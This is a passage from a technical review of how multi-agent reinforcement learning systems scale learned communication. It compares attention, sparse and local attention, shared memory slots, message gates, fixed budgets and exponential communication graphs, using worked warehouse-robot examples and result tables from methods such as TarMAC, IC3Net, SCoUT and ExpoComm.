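A network can learn wider gaps, and some do. Veličković and colleagues measured the range of scores in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, while it read about 4,000 tokens of code. The range, which is the widest gap a head could have produced, averaged 5.7 across the attention heads and reached 14.8 in one. In a team of 1,000, a gap of 5.7 would give the relevant message at most 23% of the weight, and a gap of 14.8 would give it more than 99.9%.

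The required gap grows only logarithmically with the number of agents, so a network can keep up if training pushes it to. Training with a small team and then running a larger one doesn't provide that push. With ten agents, a gap of 5 already gives the relevant message 95% of the weight, which leaves little error for training to correct, but in a team of 1,000 the same gap gives it 13%. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same logarithmic requirement for language models and warns that ordinary training may not meet it. Wider gaps also need larger network weights, which, according to Veličković and colleagues, encourage overfitting and make it more likely that the wrong item scores highest.

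Using several attention heads doesn't help either. Each head has its own queries, signatures and values, so a robot with four heads can look for the key holder and three other things at once. But each head still divides its weight among the same N − 1 messages and needs the same gap in scores. Four heads also do four times as much scoring as one.

Multiplying the scores by s · log n, where s is a learned constant, works better. The top item's weight then tends to 1 as n grows, whenever its lead exceeds 1/s. Nakanishi (2025) proposed this rule in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* after training a language model that could learn a separate multiplier for its scores at every text length. The learned multipliers followed the logarithm of the length. The last row of the table applies the rule to the warehouse example. An agent can easily use it because it can count its messages. The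 multiplier needed depends on how the scores are distributed, and *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) finds that the square root of log n is enough in some models.

*Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that TarMAC did poorly or failed to train in some experiments. The paper instead gives each message a separate weight between 0 and 1, so raising one weight doesn't lower the others. This improved performance, but noise from irrelevant messages can still build up. If the relevant message has a weight of 0.95 and each of 998 others has a weight of 0.05, the others' weights add up to about 50.

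All of these changes deal with dilution after the messages have arrived. None of them reduces the traffic.

### Averaging against attention

*Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* (Vanneste, Somers and colleagues, 2023) compares attention with CommNet's averaging as the number of agents grows. Each agent received one of two labels, drawn from a pool of three, and had to state how many other agents had the same label. Every agent sent 16 numbers, and the episode ended after one answer. The table gives the share of agents that answered correctly, averaged over five training runs.

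| | 3 agents | 8 agents | 16 agents | 24 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Averaging | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Attention | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Averaging did at least as well at every size, which surprised the researchers. The differences are uncertain because results varied widely between runs, by 0.14 and 0.18 with eight agents. The gap also narrowed again with 24 agents.

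Dilution probably doesn't explain why attention lagged behind averaging. Every message matters equally in a counting task, so attention could return the average by scoring all messages alike. Attention also lagged when the team stayed at three and the pool grew to 24 labels, scoring 0.85 against 0.99, although each agent had only two messages to weigh. Vanneste and colleagues found that attention trained more slowly, which fits its extra parameters. Averaging also lost less information than they expected. In a small test, the agents learned to encode labels as points on a curve, placed so that the average of two messages nearly always revealed both labels.

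The experiment shows that attention has a drawback in training even in small teams. It doesn't show how well attention finds one important message among hundreds. TarMAC's own tests come closer, but they use at most 20 agents.

### Three repairs and the costs they bound

Three fixes change which messages an agent has to consider. Sparse attention gives most messages a weight of exactly zero. Local attention covers only nearby agents. Shared slots condense everyone's messages into a few summaries that all agents read. The table shows how each agent's workload changes as the team grows, assuming that agents using local attention do not relay messages and that each has a limited number of neighbours.

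| Cost per agent | Sparse attention | Local attention | Shared slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | Grows | Bounded | Bounded, except at the hub |
| Messages received | Grows | Bounded | Bounded, except at the hub |
| Computation | Grows | Bounded | Bounded, except at the hub |
| Training memory | Grows | Bounded | Bounded |
| Delay | Bounded | Grows if distant news matters | Bounded |

### Sparse attention

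In *Scaling Up Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Systems*, Sun, Shen and How (2020) wanted an alternative to softmax, which never returns zero and so keeps every agent connected to every other. Keeping only the k highest scores would cut links, but the abrupt cut-off can disrupt gradient-based training. They built on sparsemax, which subtracts the same threshold from every score and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the threshold so that the remaining weights add up to 1. They added a small learned network that adjusts the scores first, so the number of zeros can vary with the situation.

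Sparsemax removes the dilution in the warehouse example. With a gap of 3, the relevant message gets a weight of 1, whether there are ten agents or a thousand. Even with a gap of 0.5, it gets slightly more than half the weight.

The threshold depends on all the scores, however, so an agent needs every signature before it can compute which weights are zero. Agents could broadcast signatures first and send values only on request. With TarMAC's message sizes, that would save at most two thirds of the traffic, and a team of 1,000 would still deliver 64 megabytes of signatures per round. The requests would also add traffic and delay.

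Zero weights also make training harder, because a message with zero weight passes back no gradient, so the agent gets no signal that it should have used the message. *S2RL* (2022), which applies attention to the things a single agent observes, reports that simply replacing dense attention with sparse attention made performance worse. It instead trains a dense and a sparse version side by side with shared parameters. By contrast, *Attention, Filling in The Gaps for Generalization in Routing Problems* (2022) reports that a related function made a network that plans vehicle routes generalise significantly better, and names dilution as a probable cause of the network's earlier weakness.

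### Local attention

If each of a robot's eight nearest neighbours scores 3 higher than each of 991 distant robots, softmax gives the neighbours only 14% of the weight in total. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) proves that, if the score gap is fixed, the distant items' share tends to 100% as their number grows. Leaving distant robots out of the calculation gives the neighbours all the weight.

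*MAST* (Owerko, Vatnsdal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 simulated robots that had to share out 100 goals in a square kilometre. Each robot gives weight only to others within a set radius and receives radio messages directly only from its three closest neighbours. The robots learned by imitation and reached about 85% of the goals, more than a standard decentralised assignment algorithm. The printed formula leaves distant robots in the denominator, so they would still dilute the attention weights if the code did the same. The usual method removes them from both the numerator and the denominator.

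The radius limits which messages a robot uses, but not how many it receives. Each robot stores the latest message from every robot it has heard of, directly or through others, and passes these messages on. With three neighbours, a robot can receive up to 300 stored messages per exchange in a team of 100, and up to 3,000 in a team of 1,000. The designers could have the robots drop messages from far away, but attention runs in several layers and each layer extends a robot's reach by another radius, so the cut-off would have to be several radii away.

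A strict limit on neighbours does bound the traffic. If each robot listens only to its k nearest neighbours, it receives k messages. On a flat floor it can be among the k nearest of only about 6k others, so the number it has to send is limited too. *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (Jensen and Goppelsroeder, 2026) applied the same limit to training. Each agent's critic sees only the k closest agents, so its input stays the same size as the team grows. Finding the closest agents still means comparing all pairs, but calculating a distance takes far less compute than running a larger network. The method matched or beat the version whose critics see every agent.

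Local attention fails when the agent that matters is far away. Sun and colleagues give the example of a footballer about to receive a long pass. The key holder may also be far away, and other robots would then have to relay the message, which adds delay.

### Shared slots and the hub

*Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021) replaced attention between all pairs of modules in a neural network with a small shared memory. Modules compete to write to it, and then all of them read it. The shared memory did better than pairwise attention on a range of visual reasoning tests.

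With K slots, N agents need about N · K scores to write and as many to read. Eight slots and 1,000 agents require 16,000 scores, compared with a million for TarMAC. With ten agents, the slots require 160 scores, compared with 100, so they reduce the number of scores only in larger teams. *Gamma-World* (2026) uses the idea to generate a simulated world for several players at once. Each player's data interacts only with itself and a few hub tokens, so attention computation grows linearly with the number of players instead of quadratically.

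In *Gamma-World*, the hub is a block of memory in the same program as the players. A team of robots would have to host it on a robot or server. *Stateful active facilitator* (2022) has cooperating agents write to and read from a shared memory during training, when they all run on one machine anyway. If the agents also use this memory during execution, some robot or server has to receive a message from each of them.

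In a warehouse of 1,000 robots with eight slots, each as long as a TarMAC value, the hub would receive about 192 kilobytes per round, as much as each TarMAC agent does. It would then send about one kilobyte to each robot. Total traffic would be about 1.2 megabytes instead of 192, which a server with a good connection could easily handle. But the hub's load still grows with the team, and if the hub fails, every robot loses its messages. Dilution also returns at the hub if it fills the slots by softmax, because each slot then averages over all N messages. The robots, however, choose among only eight slots when they read.

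Language-model agents can use the same design. *LatCom* (2026) compresses the internal representations of several sender agents into a fixed number of slots, so the receiver's input no longer grows with the number of senders. The compressor's input still grows, because it reads everything the senders produce. A tree of smaller hubs, each with a fixed number of inputs, would bound the load on every hub. The delay would then grow with the logarithm of the team's size, as it usually does when the number of incoming messages is capped.

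## Gates, budgets and learned routing

Attention sorts messages after they arrive, so it cannot reduce the traffic that delivers them. To do that, agents have to decide beforehand whether a message is worth sending and who should get it. A scheme for making these decisions can limit three things:

- Sending: how many messages one agent transmits per step.
- Receiving: how many messages reach one agent per step.
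- Choosing: how many possible recipients an agent compares before it sends.

Limiting one of these does not limit the others. If every robot sends a single message to the foreman robot, the number the foreman receives still grows with the number of robots.

### Gates

The simplest decision is whether to speak at all. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, added this decision to CommNet and called the result IC3Net. A small network reads agent k's internal state hₖ and outputs gₖ = 1 to broadcast or gₖ = 0 to stay silent. Agent j then receives

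cⱼ = (1 / (J − 1)) · C · Σ gₖ hₖ, summed over all agents k other than j,

where C is a learned matrix and J is the number of agents. Gradients cannot pass through a yes-or-no decision, so the gate learns from reward by trial and error.

In one test, predators searched a grid for a stationary prey. When they competed, with each new arrival reducing the reward of those already there, they broadcast while searching and stopped once they had reached the prey. When each arrival raised everyone's reward, the gates stayed open almost all the time. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest fixing the gate open in cooperative tasks, as they did for the road junction. There, IC3Net succeeded in 89.3% of runs on the medium map, compared with 54.3% for CommNet. Because the gate was fixed, this improvement must have come from training each car on its own reward.

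If sending messages carries no penalty, training on reward does little to make a gate close. Silence increases reward only if a message would help a rival, distract a teammate or incur a penalty that the designer has built into the training. Researchers are still looking for better criteria, and *When to Communicate* (August 2026) bases the decision on a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Even a gate that stays closed most of the time does not bound the traffic. Suppose each link opens with probability 0.1.

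| | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links in use per step | 9 | 990 | 99,900 |
| Messages each agent receives | 0.9 | 9.9 | 99.9 |
| Probability that would hold each agent to 5 messages | 0.56 | 0.051 | 0.005 |

The gate cuts traffic by nine tenths at every team size, but the remaining tenth still grows with the square of the number of agents, N. To keep the number of messages each agent receives bounded, the probability that a gate opens would have to fall in proportion to 1/N. A gate whose only input is its own agent's state has no direct information about N, so a team trained with ten agents would keep roughly the same probability with a thousand.

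*Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Ding, Huang and Lu, 2020) puts a gate on each pair of agents. In its scheme, I2C, a small network uses agent i's own observation to predict whether i needs to hear from agent j. If so, i sends a one-number request, and j replies with an encoding of its observation. To label training data for this network, the algorithm uses a centralised critic's values to calculate how likely agent i would be to choose each action if it took j's action into account and if it ignored j. If the divergence between the two sets of probabilities reaches a threshold, the algorithm labels the pair as worth connecting.

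I2C worked well in a task where seven agents had to spread out over seven landmarks and each could contact only its three nearest teammates. The agents covered 6.1 landmarks on average, compared with 4.7 when every agent always contacted all three teammates, and 4.8 when agents exchanged about as many messages as under I2C but with randomly chosen partners. I2C agents used more than 80% of their possible contacts early on, while they settled who would go where, and about 10% by the end.

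On the road junction, Ding and colleagues removed the three-neighbour limit and let each car decide at every step whether to request TarMAC messages from all the others. On the hard map, with up to 20 cars, communication fell by nearly 37% and the success rate rose from 89.2% to 92.2%. But the saving is again a proportion, so if it stayed the same in a team of 1,000, about 629,000 of the 999,000 links would remain in use. The threshold for the labels is also relative, because they chose it from percentiles of the effects in their training data, such as the 80th. In the landmark task, the three-neighbour limit bounded communication, and the gate only reduced it further.

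Another kind of gate compares a message with the previous one. *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme called TMC, in which an agent broadcasts only if its message has changed by more than a threshold or it has been silent for longer than a set window. Receivers reuse an agent's last message until it expires. This would suit a key holder that has parked for a while. But the window forces every agent to broadcast periodically. With a window of ten steps, 1,000 agents would receive at least 90,000 messages per step in total, even if nothing ever changed.

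Jiang and Lu (2018), in *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, avoid quadratic growth by limiting how many collaborators an agent can choose. In their method, ATOC, each agent uses a gate to decide every 15 steps whether to start a group. If it starts one, it picks at most m collaborators from the teammates it can see, preferring those not already in a group and, among those, the nearest. The members then pool their internal states through a recurrent network, and an agent in two groups carries information from one to the other. To train the gate, the algorithm compares the critic's values for the members' actions with and without communication, so agents learn to start groups where communication improved the expected reward.

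Jiang and Lu used ATOC to train 50 agents to cover 50 landmarks, with each agent observing its three nearest teammates. ATOC earned more reward than CommNet or the same agents without communication. Each agent chooses from only three candidates. On a flat map, it can be among the three nearest teammates of only about 18 others, so the number of groups it can join is also limited. ATOC therefore limits how much each agent sends and receives and how many teammates it chooses from, but an agent cannot start a group with a teammate it cannot see.

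### Fixed budgets

A designer can also fix the amount of communication in advance. *Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2019) introduces SchedNet, which lets only K agents broadcast at each step because robots on one radio channel interfere with each other if too many transmit at once. The designer also limits the number of bits. Each agent uses its own observation to compute a weight for how important its information is, and the K agents with the highest weights broadcast. Kim and colleagues note that agents can work out who broadcasts without a coordinator, using the carrier-sensing method behind Wi-Fi. Ding and colleagues object that SchedNet needs every agent's observations, but as Kim and colleagues describe it, only the critic needs them, and only in training.

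SchedNet's tests were small. In one, four predators hunted a moving prey, and only one predator could speak at each step. One predator saw a 5 × 5 area and the others saw 3 × 3. SchedNet did 43% better than a version in which the predators took turns speaking. In a sample of 25 steps, the predator with the wider view spoke 14 times. In a navigation task with two agents, SchedNet did 32% better than taking turns. Unlimited communication did best in both tasks.

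SchedNet meets the strict definition of a bounded cost, because an agent sends at most one message, receives at most K and compares no recipients. However, the whole team shares those K messages. With K = 1, the channel suits the key holder, whose position many robots need, but if 50 pairs of robots are about to meet in 50 different corridors, the last warning would go out 49 steps after the first. Short-range radios could reuse the channel in different parts of the warehouse, and K would then limit each neighbourhood instead of the whole team.

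*Learning Multi-Agent Communication from Graph Modeling Perspective* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) limits the number of links between agents. Its scheme, CommFormer, learns a single graph in which each of N agents sends to S · N others, where S is a share that the designer chooses. The graph starts as an N × N table of adjustable scores, and each agent keeps the links with its highest scores. Training alternates between improving the agents' networks for the current graph and improving the scores for the current networks. After training, the graph stays fixed, so agents do not have to choose recipients when they act.

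With 40% of links open (S = 0.4), CommFormer nearly matched a version with every link open on StarCraft maps with up to 27 friendly units. On the largest map, it won 96.9% of battles, compared with 100% for the fully connected version. But at a fixed S, the number of recipients grows with the team, so 0.4 means 4 recipients in a team of ten, 40 in a team of 100 and 400 in a team of 1,000. Limiting that number would require S to fall as teams grow, but Hu and colleagues found that it had to rise. On an easy map with nine units, one recipient per agent was enough to win every battle, whereas harder maps with more units required a larger share. Because difficulty and team size increased together, it is unclear how much of the rise in S was due to team size.

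A fixed graph also cannot adapt if robot 12 hands the storeroom key to robot 40, because the links chosen for the key holder still start at robot 12. *Communication Learning in Multi-Agent Systems from Graph Modeling Perspective* (2024) extends CommFormer by letting each agent decide at every step whether to receive shared information. The extended version does about as well as the original in most scenarios, but its gate cannot create the new links that robot 40 needs. CommFormer also generates the agents' actions one after another, so that later agents can consider earlier choices. With 100 agents, this takes 100 rounds of computation per game step.

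### Forwarding messages

Short-range links keep all three costs low but do not reach distant agents directly. Guo, Shi and Fan (2023), in *Scalable Communication for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Transformer-Based Email Mechanism*, propose a scheme called TEM, in which agents forward messages much as office workers forward emails. An agent either stays silent or messages one of its few nearest teammates. The recipient adds its own observation to the message and decides whether to forward it, and to whom. The chain ends when an agent stays silent or picks a teammate that has already messaged it, or when the step's communication rounds run out.

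In training, agent i maximises

Σⱼ P(i writes to j) · Γⱼ + δ · P(i stays silent),

where Γⱼ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between agent j's action probabilities with and without the message. The first term rewards messages that would change what the recipient does. The second rewards silence, which gives the agents the reason to stop talking that IC3Net's gates lacked.

Guo and colleagues trained seven agents to cover seven landmarks, then ran the same network with nine agents and nine landmarks. The agents collided 9.0 times on average, compared with 28.8 for agents that had also trained as a team of seven but without messages. Their reward was −45.8, higher than the −57.5 of those agents and the −50.8 of agents without messages that had trained as a team of nine. Rewards varied by 13 to 25 points from run to run, so the difference in collisions is the more reliable result. The researchers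 leave teams of hundreds to future work.

TEM's computation and communication should stay bounded in such teams, because each agent considers only its neighbours and the number of rounds is fixed. These limits also restrict how far a message can travel. Each agent stores incoming messages in a fixed-length queue that drops the oldest first, so a long chain loses its original observation first. The queue also empties at the start of every step. A robot on the far side of a large warehouse would never receive the key holder's message.

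### Why choosing a recipient is hard to learn

A team of N agents has N(N − 1) possible links, each open or closed, so there are 2^(N(N − 1)) possible communication graphs. That is 64 graphs for three agents, about 10²⁷ for ten and about 10²⁹⁸⁰ for a hundred. Vora and colleagues call choosing among these graphs a key bottleneck in scaling learned communication.

Each agent's choice is easier than this number suggests, because no agent picks a whole graph. In a team of 100, an agent that writes to at most one teammate has 100 options, counting silence. Credit assignment, or finding out which option helped, is harder. Suppose 100 messages go out in one step and each changes the team's later reward by a random amount of similar size. One message then accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward, and measuring its effect takes roughly 100 times as much experience as it would if it were the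 only message. Rewards may also come long after the message that made them possible. Credit assignment gets harder as the team grows, even if each agent still sends only one message.

The schemes above partly avoid this problem. I2C trains its gates on how much one agent's action should affect another's choice, while TEM and ToM2C use how much a message changes what its recipient does. But a message can change a decision for the worse. ATOC measures the gain in expected reward, but only for a whole group, so a useless message in a successful group also gets credit.

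### Temporary groups in SCoUT

SCoUT, a method by Vora and colleagues, narrows the choice of recipient during training and estimates the value of each message separately. All agents run the same recurrent network, which outputs an action, a decision on whether to send a message, and a score for every possible recipient. Each message is a list of 96 numbers that arrives one step later.

Every ten steps, the training algorithm assigns the agents to M groups. For the simulated battles, M is the square root of the team size, rounded down, so 100 agents form ten groups. The assignment is soft, meaning that each agent has a set of weights over the groups that add up to 1. The algorithm computes them by comparing a learned description of the agent with a learned prototype of each group, and adds random noise so that training explores different groupings. The affinity between agents i and j is then

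Gᵢⱼ = Σ_g Y(i, g) · Y(j, g),

where Y(i, g) is agent i's weight for group g. Suppose there are two groups, and agent A has weights 0.9 and 0.1, agent B has 0.8 and 0.2, and agent C has 0.1 and 0.9. The affinity between A and B is 0.74, and between A and C it is 0.18.

SCoUT adds log Gᵢⱼ to agent i's score for recipient j before the softmax, which multiplies the recipient's weight by Gᵢⱼ. If A's scores for B and C are equal, A is about four times as likely to write to B as to C. The affinities stay the same for ten steps, so agents can gain experience with the same likely partners. The bias is slight early in training, when the group weights are nearly even, and can grow as a temperature setting falls. One training term moves agents into the same group when a separate network predicts that messages between them are useful. Another keeps the groups from becoming very unequal in size.

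The groups also simplify the critic, which estimates one value per group instead of one per agent. Agent i's estimate is the average of the group values, weighted by its membership in each group. If the two groups have values of 2 and 5, A's estimate is 2.3 and C's is 4.7. For 100 agents, the critic has ten outputs instead of 100, though it still takes the state of the whole game as input.

### Crediting a single message

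If several messages reach agent j in the same step, its mailbox combines them into one attention-weighted average. To credit agent i's message, the algorithm removes it, rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1, and asks a critic to value both versions:

credit for sending = V(s′, mailbox of j) − V(s′, mailbox of j without i's message),

where s′ is the next state. Suppose three messages have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Without the first, the other two have weights 0.6 and 0.4. If the critic predicts a future reward of 3.2 with the message and 2.9 without it, agent i gets a credit of 0.3 and becomes more likely to send in similar situations. Vora and colleagues call the altered version a counterfactual mailbox. The method needs no extra simulation, only a second run of the critic, and all the other messages stay the same, which removes most of the noise described above.

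A second network handles the choice of recipient by predicting how useful a message from agent i would be to each possible recipient. A choice counts as good if the predicted usefulness for that recipient is above average.

Unlike the tests in I2C and TEM, this one estimates whether a message helps, not just whether it changes a decision. It depends on an accurate critic. Like ToM2C's rule, it also gives almost no credit to either teammate when two send the same warning. Vora and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not capture how messages interact.

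After training, each agent keeps only its own network. The groups, the affinity bias and both critics are discarded, so the recipient scores have to reproduce whatever was useful in the grouping. They seem to do so partly. In battles of 100 against 100, 41% of messages went to members of the sender's own group, compared with 10% for random groups of equal size. That 10% would be higher if group sizes differed.

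### What SCoUT bounds

The table compares the schemes during execution. For ATOC and TEM, it assumes that each agent considers a fixed number of nearest neighbours.

| Scheme | Messages one agent sends | Messages one agent receives | Recipients one agent compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC3Net | One broadcast | Up to N − 1 | None |
| ATOC | Bounded | Bounded | Bounded |
| SchedNet | One broadcast | At most K | None |
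| CommFormer | S · N | Grows with N | None, the graph is fixed |
| TEM | Bounded | Bounded | Bounded |
| SCoUT | At most one | Up to N − 1 | N |

SCoUT's N recipient scores take little computation, because its network's last layer needs only 64 multiplications per score. The larger difficulty is that each score is tied to a particular teammate's number, so engineers cannot train SCoUT on a small team and deploy it on a larger one the way Guo and colleagues did with TEM.

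The inbox may be less of a problem in practice than in the worst case, depending on whom the agents write to. If 1,000 agents each wrote to a random teammate, the fullest inbox would typically hold five or six messages. But agents learn to write where it helps, and if most robots had a question for the key holder, its inbox could fill with hundreds. The attention average would condense these into 96 numbers, diluting each message.

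### Battles with 100 agents a side

Vora and colleagues tested SCoUT in Battle, a grid game in which two teams try to eliminate each other within 200 steps. They trained each method for four million steps against opponents with a pretrained policy, using the same population size in training and testing. They compared SCoUT with CommFormer, with ExpoComm, a scheme by Li and colleagues in which the designer sets the communication links in advance, and with IDQN, whose agents learn independently and send no messages.

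| Method, 100 against 100 | Games won | Opponents eliminated | Average steps to eliminate half |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoUT | 100% | 99% | 31 |
| ExpoComm, links change over time | 96.4% | 75% | 101 |
| ExpoComm, links stay the same | 65% | 36% | Rarely did |
| IDQN | 0% | 0% | Never did |
| CommFormer | 0% | 0% | Never did |

SCoUT and the better version of ExpoComm have similar win rates, but SCoUT eliminated nearly all opponents and was three times as fast.

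CommFormer's 0% is weak evidence about its ability to handle large teams, because its training stopped at about 35% of the planned steps. But unfinished training cannot be the whole explanation, because CommFormer also scored 0% at 20 and 64 agents a side, where Vora and colleagues do not report stopping training early. Four million steps may be too few for it, since Hu and colleagues used ten million on their map with 27 units.

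The other baselines raise similar doubts. The opposing team used a policy trained with IDQN, so an IDQN team with enough training should win some games, but it won none at any size. ExpoComm lost every game at 20 a side and won 95% at 64, the opposite of what we would expect if it struggled with scale. The results therefore reflect how quickly each method learns this game as well as how it copes with size. Vora and colleagues also tried 16 combinations of group number and group duration for SCoUT at 64 agents a side, and the setting they used in the main experiments performed best. They don't describe a similar search for the baselines.

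### Pursuit with 100 agents

In the second game, Pursuit, pursuers try to surround evaders that move at random. Each pursuer sees a 7 × 7 area, and catching an evader in the open takes four pursuers, one on each side. Pursuers earn a reward only for a catch, so useful messages get no immediate reward. Vora and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of SCoUT in Pursuit. The table shows the average share of evaders caught within 500 steps.

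| Pursuers / evaders | 20 / 8 | 40 / 16 | 60 / 24 | 80 / 32 | 100 / 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoUT | 94% | 93% | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Without counterfactual mailbox | 72% | 18% | 28% | 29% | 58% |
| Without groups | 57% | 10% | 14% | 37% | 41% |
| ExpoComm | 86% | 58% | 62% | 72% | 69% |

With 100 pursuers, SCoUT caught 88% of the evaders, about 35 of 40, but never caught all of them in a test game. With 20 pursuers, it caught all the evaders in 70% of games. The drop does not mean that coordination broke down, because if each evader had an independent 88% chance of being caught, the team would catch all 40 in only 0.6% of games. The same calculation gives 61% for 20 pursuers and 31% for 40, compared with actual rates of 70% and 50%.

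Both reduced versions did much worse than the full method at every size. The experiment does not show how much the recipient bias contributed, because removing the groups also removed the group-level critic. The losses also do not grow steadily with team size, since both versions did worst with 40 pursuers and partly recovered at 100. One possible reason is crowding. The map grows more slowly than the team, so the space per pursuer falls from 80 squares in the smallest game to 36 in the largest, and pursuers in large games have more teammates nearby.

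The experiments also lack a version of SCoUT that keeps the groups and the critic but sends no messages. IDQN agents send no messages, but they also learn by a different algorithm. The group-level critic may account for much of SCoUT's advantage, since it would help agents learn even if their messages carried nothing useful. The results therefore show that the whole method works with 100 agents, but not how much communication contributes.

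### Beyond 100 agents

No team in these experiments had more than 100 learning agents. Yang and colleagues trained mean-field agents, which send no learned messages, in teams of up to 1,000, though on a much simpler task. SCoUT's training would need much more computation with thousands of agents, because one of its networks predicts how useful a message from each agent to every other agent would be. That takes 9,900 predictions per step for 100 agents and 999,000 for 1,000. SCoUT learns from batches of 2,048 steps, so a batch with 1,000 agents would need about two billion predictions.

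The groups could reduce the computation needed to choose a recipient. With 1,000 agents in 31 groups of about 32, an agent could choose a group and then a member, comparing about 63 options instead of 1,000. SCoUT does not do this, and its agents do not know who belongs to which group during execution. Each agent could work out its own group from its own state, but it would have to tell the others. If every agent broadcast its group number every ten steps, a team of 1,000 would deliver nearly 100,000 extra messages per step on average. Gates that open with probability 0.1 deliver as many, although each group-number message would be only a few bits long.

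## Fixed sparse networks and local neighbourhoods

Agents that learn whom to message need a lot of training to find out which links help. A designer can avoid this by fixing the links before training starts. The agents then only have to learn what to send and how to use what they receive. Some designers assign links by number, so that agent 12 always messages agents 13, 14 and 16, wherever they are. Others assign them by position, so that each robot messages the robots near it.

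### Eight agents in a ring

In a static exponential graph of eight agents, numbered 0 to 7 and arranged in a ring, each agent sends messages to the agents 1, 2 and 4 places ahead at every step, so agent 6 sends to agents 7, 0 and 2. In a one-peer exponential graph, each agent cycles through these three links in order, using one per step.

Suppose agent 0 has a piece of news in the one-peer graph, and every agent that hears it passes it on.

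| Step | Every agent sends | Agents that know the news |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 place ahead | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 2 places ahead | 0 to 3 |
| 3 | 4 places ahead | 0 to 7 |

The number of informed agents doubles at each step because each of them sends to one that has not yet heard. The distance to any agent is a sum of some of the numbers 1, 2 and 4, and those numbers give the route. Agent 5 is 4 + 1 places ahead of agent 0, so the news moves to agent 1 at the first step, stays there during the second, and moves to agent 5 at the third. News from the other seven agents spreads at the same time, so after three steps every agent has heard from all the others.

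In a team of N agents, each agent has one link for each power of two below N, which makes ⌈log₂ N⌉ links (rounding up). Li and colleagues, who brought these graphs to learned communication, give the total number of links in the static graph as N · ⌊log₂(N − 1)⌋ (rounding down). This is one link per agent too few. For eight agents it gives 16 links, but their own definition gives 24. Their formula for the one-peer cycle has the same error. Taken literally, it leaves out the longest jump, so news would need 5 steps to reach eight agents and 12 to reach 100, instead of 3 and 7.

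In the one-peer graph, each agent sends and receives one message per step and does not compare possible recipients, so its communication work does not grow with the team. Every agent receives the same number of messages, which SCoUT cannot guarantee. Spreading every agent's information to all N agents takes ⌈log₂ N⌉ steps, which grows with the team but is the fewest possible when an agent can receive only one message per step. This assumes that a message can hold all the information gathered so far, which becomes harder as the team grows.

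The design comes from work on a different problem, which is how to keep copies of one neural network in agreement while separate processors train them. Ying, Yuan and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Exponential Graph is Provably Efficient for Decentralized Deep Training*. In the one-peer version, each processor averages its numbers with those of one other processor in each round. After three rounds, eight processors each hold the exact average of all eight starting values. The result is exact only when the number of processors is a power of two. With six processors, two of the values would count double.

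Ying and colleagues warn that their analysis applies to data centres, where engineers control which machines are connected, not to wireless networks. In a warehouse, the robot 64 places ahead in the numbering may be at the far end of the building. If it is out of radio range, a single link in the graph requires several transmissions or a base station that every robot can reach.

### How ExpoComm makes messages worth relaying

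In ExpoComm, Li and colleagues' scheme, each agent computes its new message from its own history, its previous message and the messages that arrived one step earlier. If each agent reported only its own latest observation, information would travel no further than the first recipient and the network's short routes would be useless. The static version combines the incoming messages by attention. The one-peer version uses a recurrent network to add the single incoming message to a running summary. In both versions, the message stays the same length as the team grows.

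Reward alone gives little guidance about what such a summary should contain, so ExpoComm adds an auxiliary loss, an extra training target. During training, a small network f tries to reconstruct the state s of the whole environment from agent i's message mᵢ, with the loss

L = (s − f(mᵢ))².

The algorithm adds a tenth of this loss to the usual one and uses f only during training. No agent sees the whole state, so a message can score well only if it contains information from other agents' observations.

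In some tasks the state is just a long list of everyone's observations, which makes a poor target. ExpoComm then uses a contrastive loss:

L = −log [ exp(mᵢ · mⱼ / τ) / Σₘ exp(mᵢ · m / τ) ].

Here mᵢ and mⱼ are messages from two agents at the same moment, and all messages are scaled to the same length. The sum runs over mⱼ and 20 messages from moments too far apart for information to have passed between them, and τ is a constant of 0.07. The loss is about 3 if all 21 messages resemble mᵢ equally, and falls towards zero as messages from the same moment become more alike and messages from different moments become more distinct.

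The agents could all keep this second loss low by sending only the number of the current step, because their messages would then agree at each moment and differ between moments. Agents can observe the time in the maintenance tasks where ExpoComm uses this loss, so the reward has to push the messages towards anything more useful.

When Li and colleagues removed the memory from the message generator, performance dropped, most clearly in a pursuit game. Without the auxiliary loss, agents could make worse decisions with messages than without them.

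### ExpoComm with 20 to 100 agents

Li and colleagues ran 12 scenarios with 20 to 100 agents, training each method five times from different random starting points. Six of the scenarios came from two grid games, Battle and a pursuit game. The one-peer version did best in most of these six, although it sends the fewest messages.

The other half were infrastructure maintenance tasks. Each agent looks after one component that slowly deteriorates, and at each step it inspects the component, repairs it or does nothing. The team pays for inspections, repairs and the risk that the system fails. It also pays a shared fee at any step when an agent works, so it saves money by doing jobs at the same step. Scores compare the team's total cost with that of hand-written expert rules, so a score of 27.3 means the team's cost was 27.3% lower.

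The table shows the results with 100 agents and the standard deviation over the five runs. The random graphs use the same memory and auxiliary loss as ExpoComm, but their links are random.

| 100 agents | No messages | Random, 1 link | Random, 7 links | ExpoComm, 1 link | ExpoComm, 7 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent damage | 12.9 ± 6.9 | 21.9 ± 6.0 | 18.4 ± 12.9 | 27.3 ± 13.3 | 27.8 ± 5.7 |
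| Correlated damage | −40.2 ± 96.4 | −65.1 ± 65.1 | 9.8 ± 32.3 | 19.2 ± 23.9 | 17.3 ± 22.7 |
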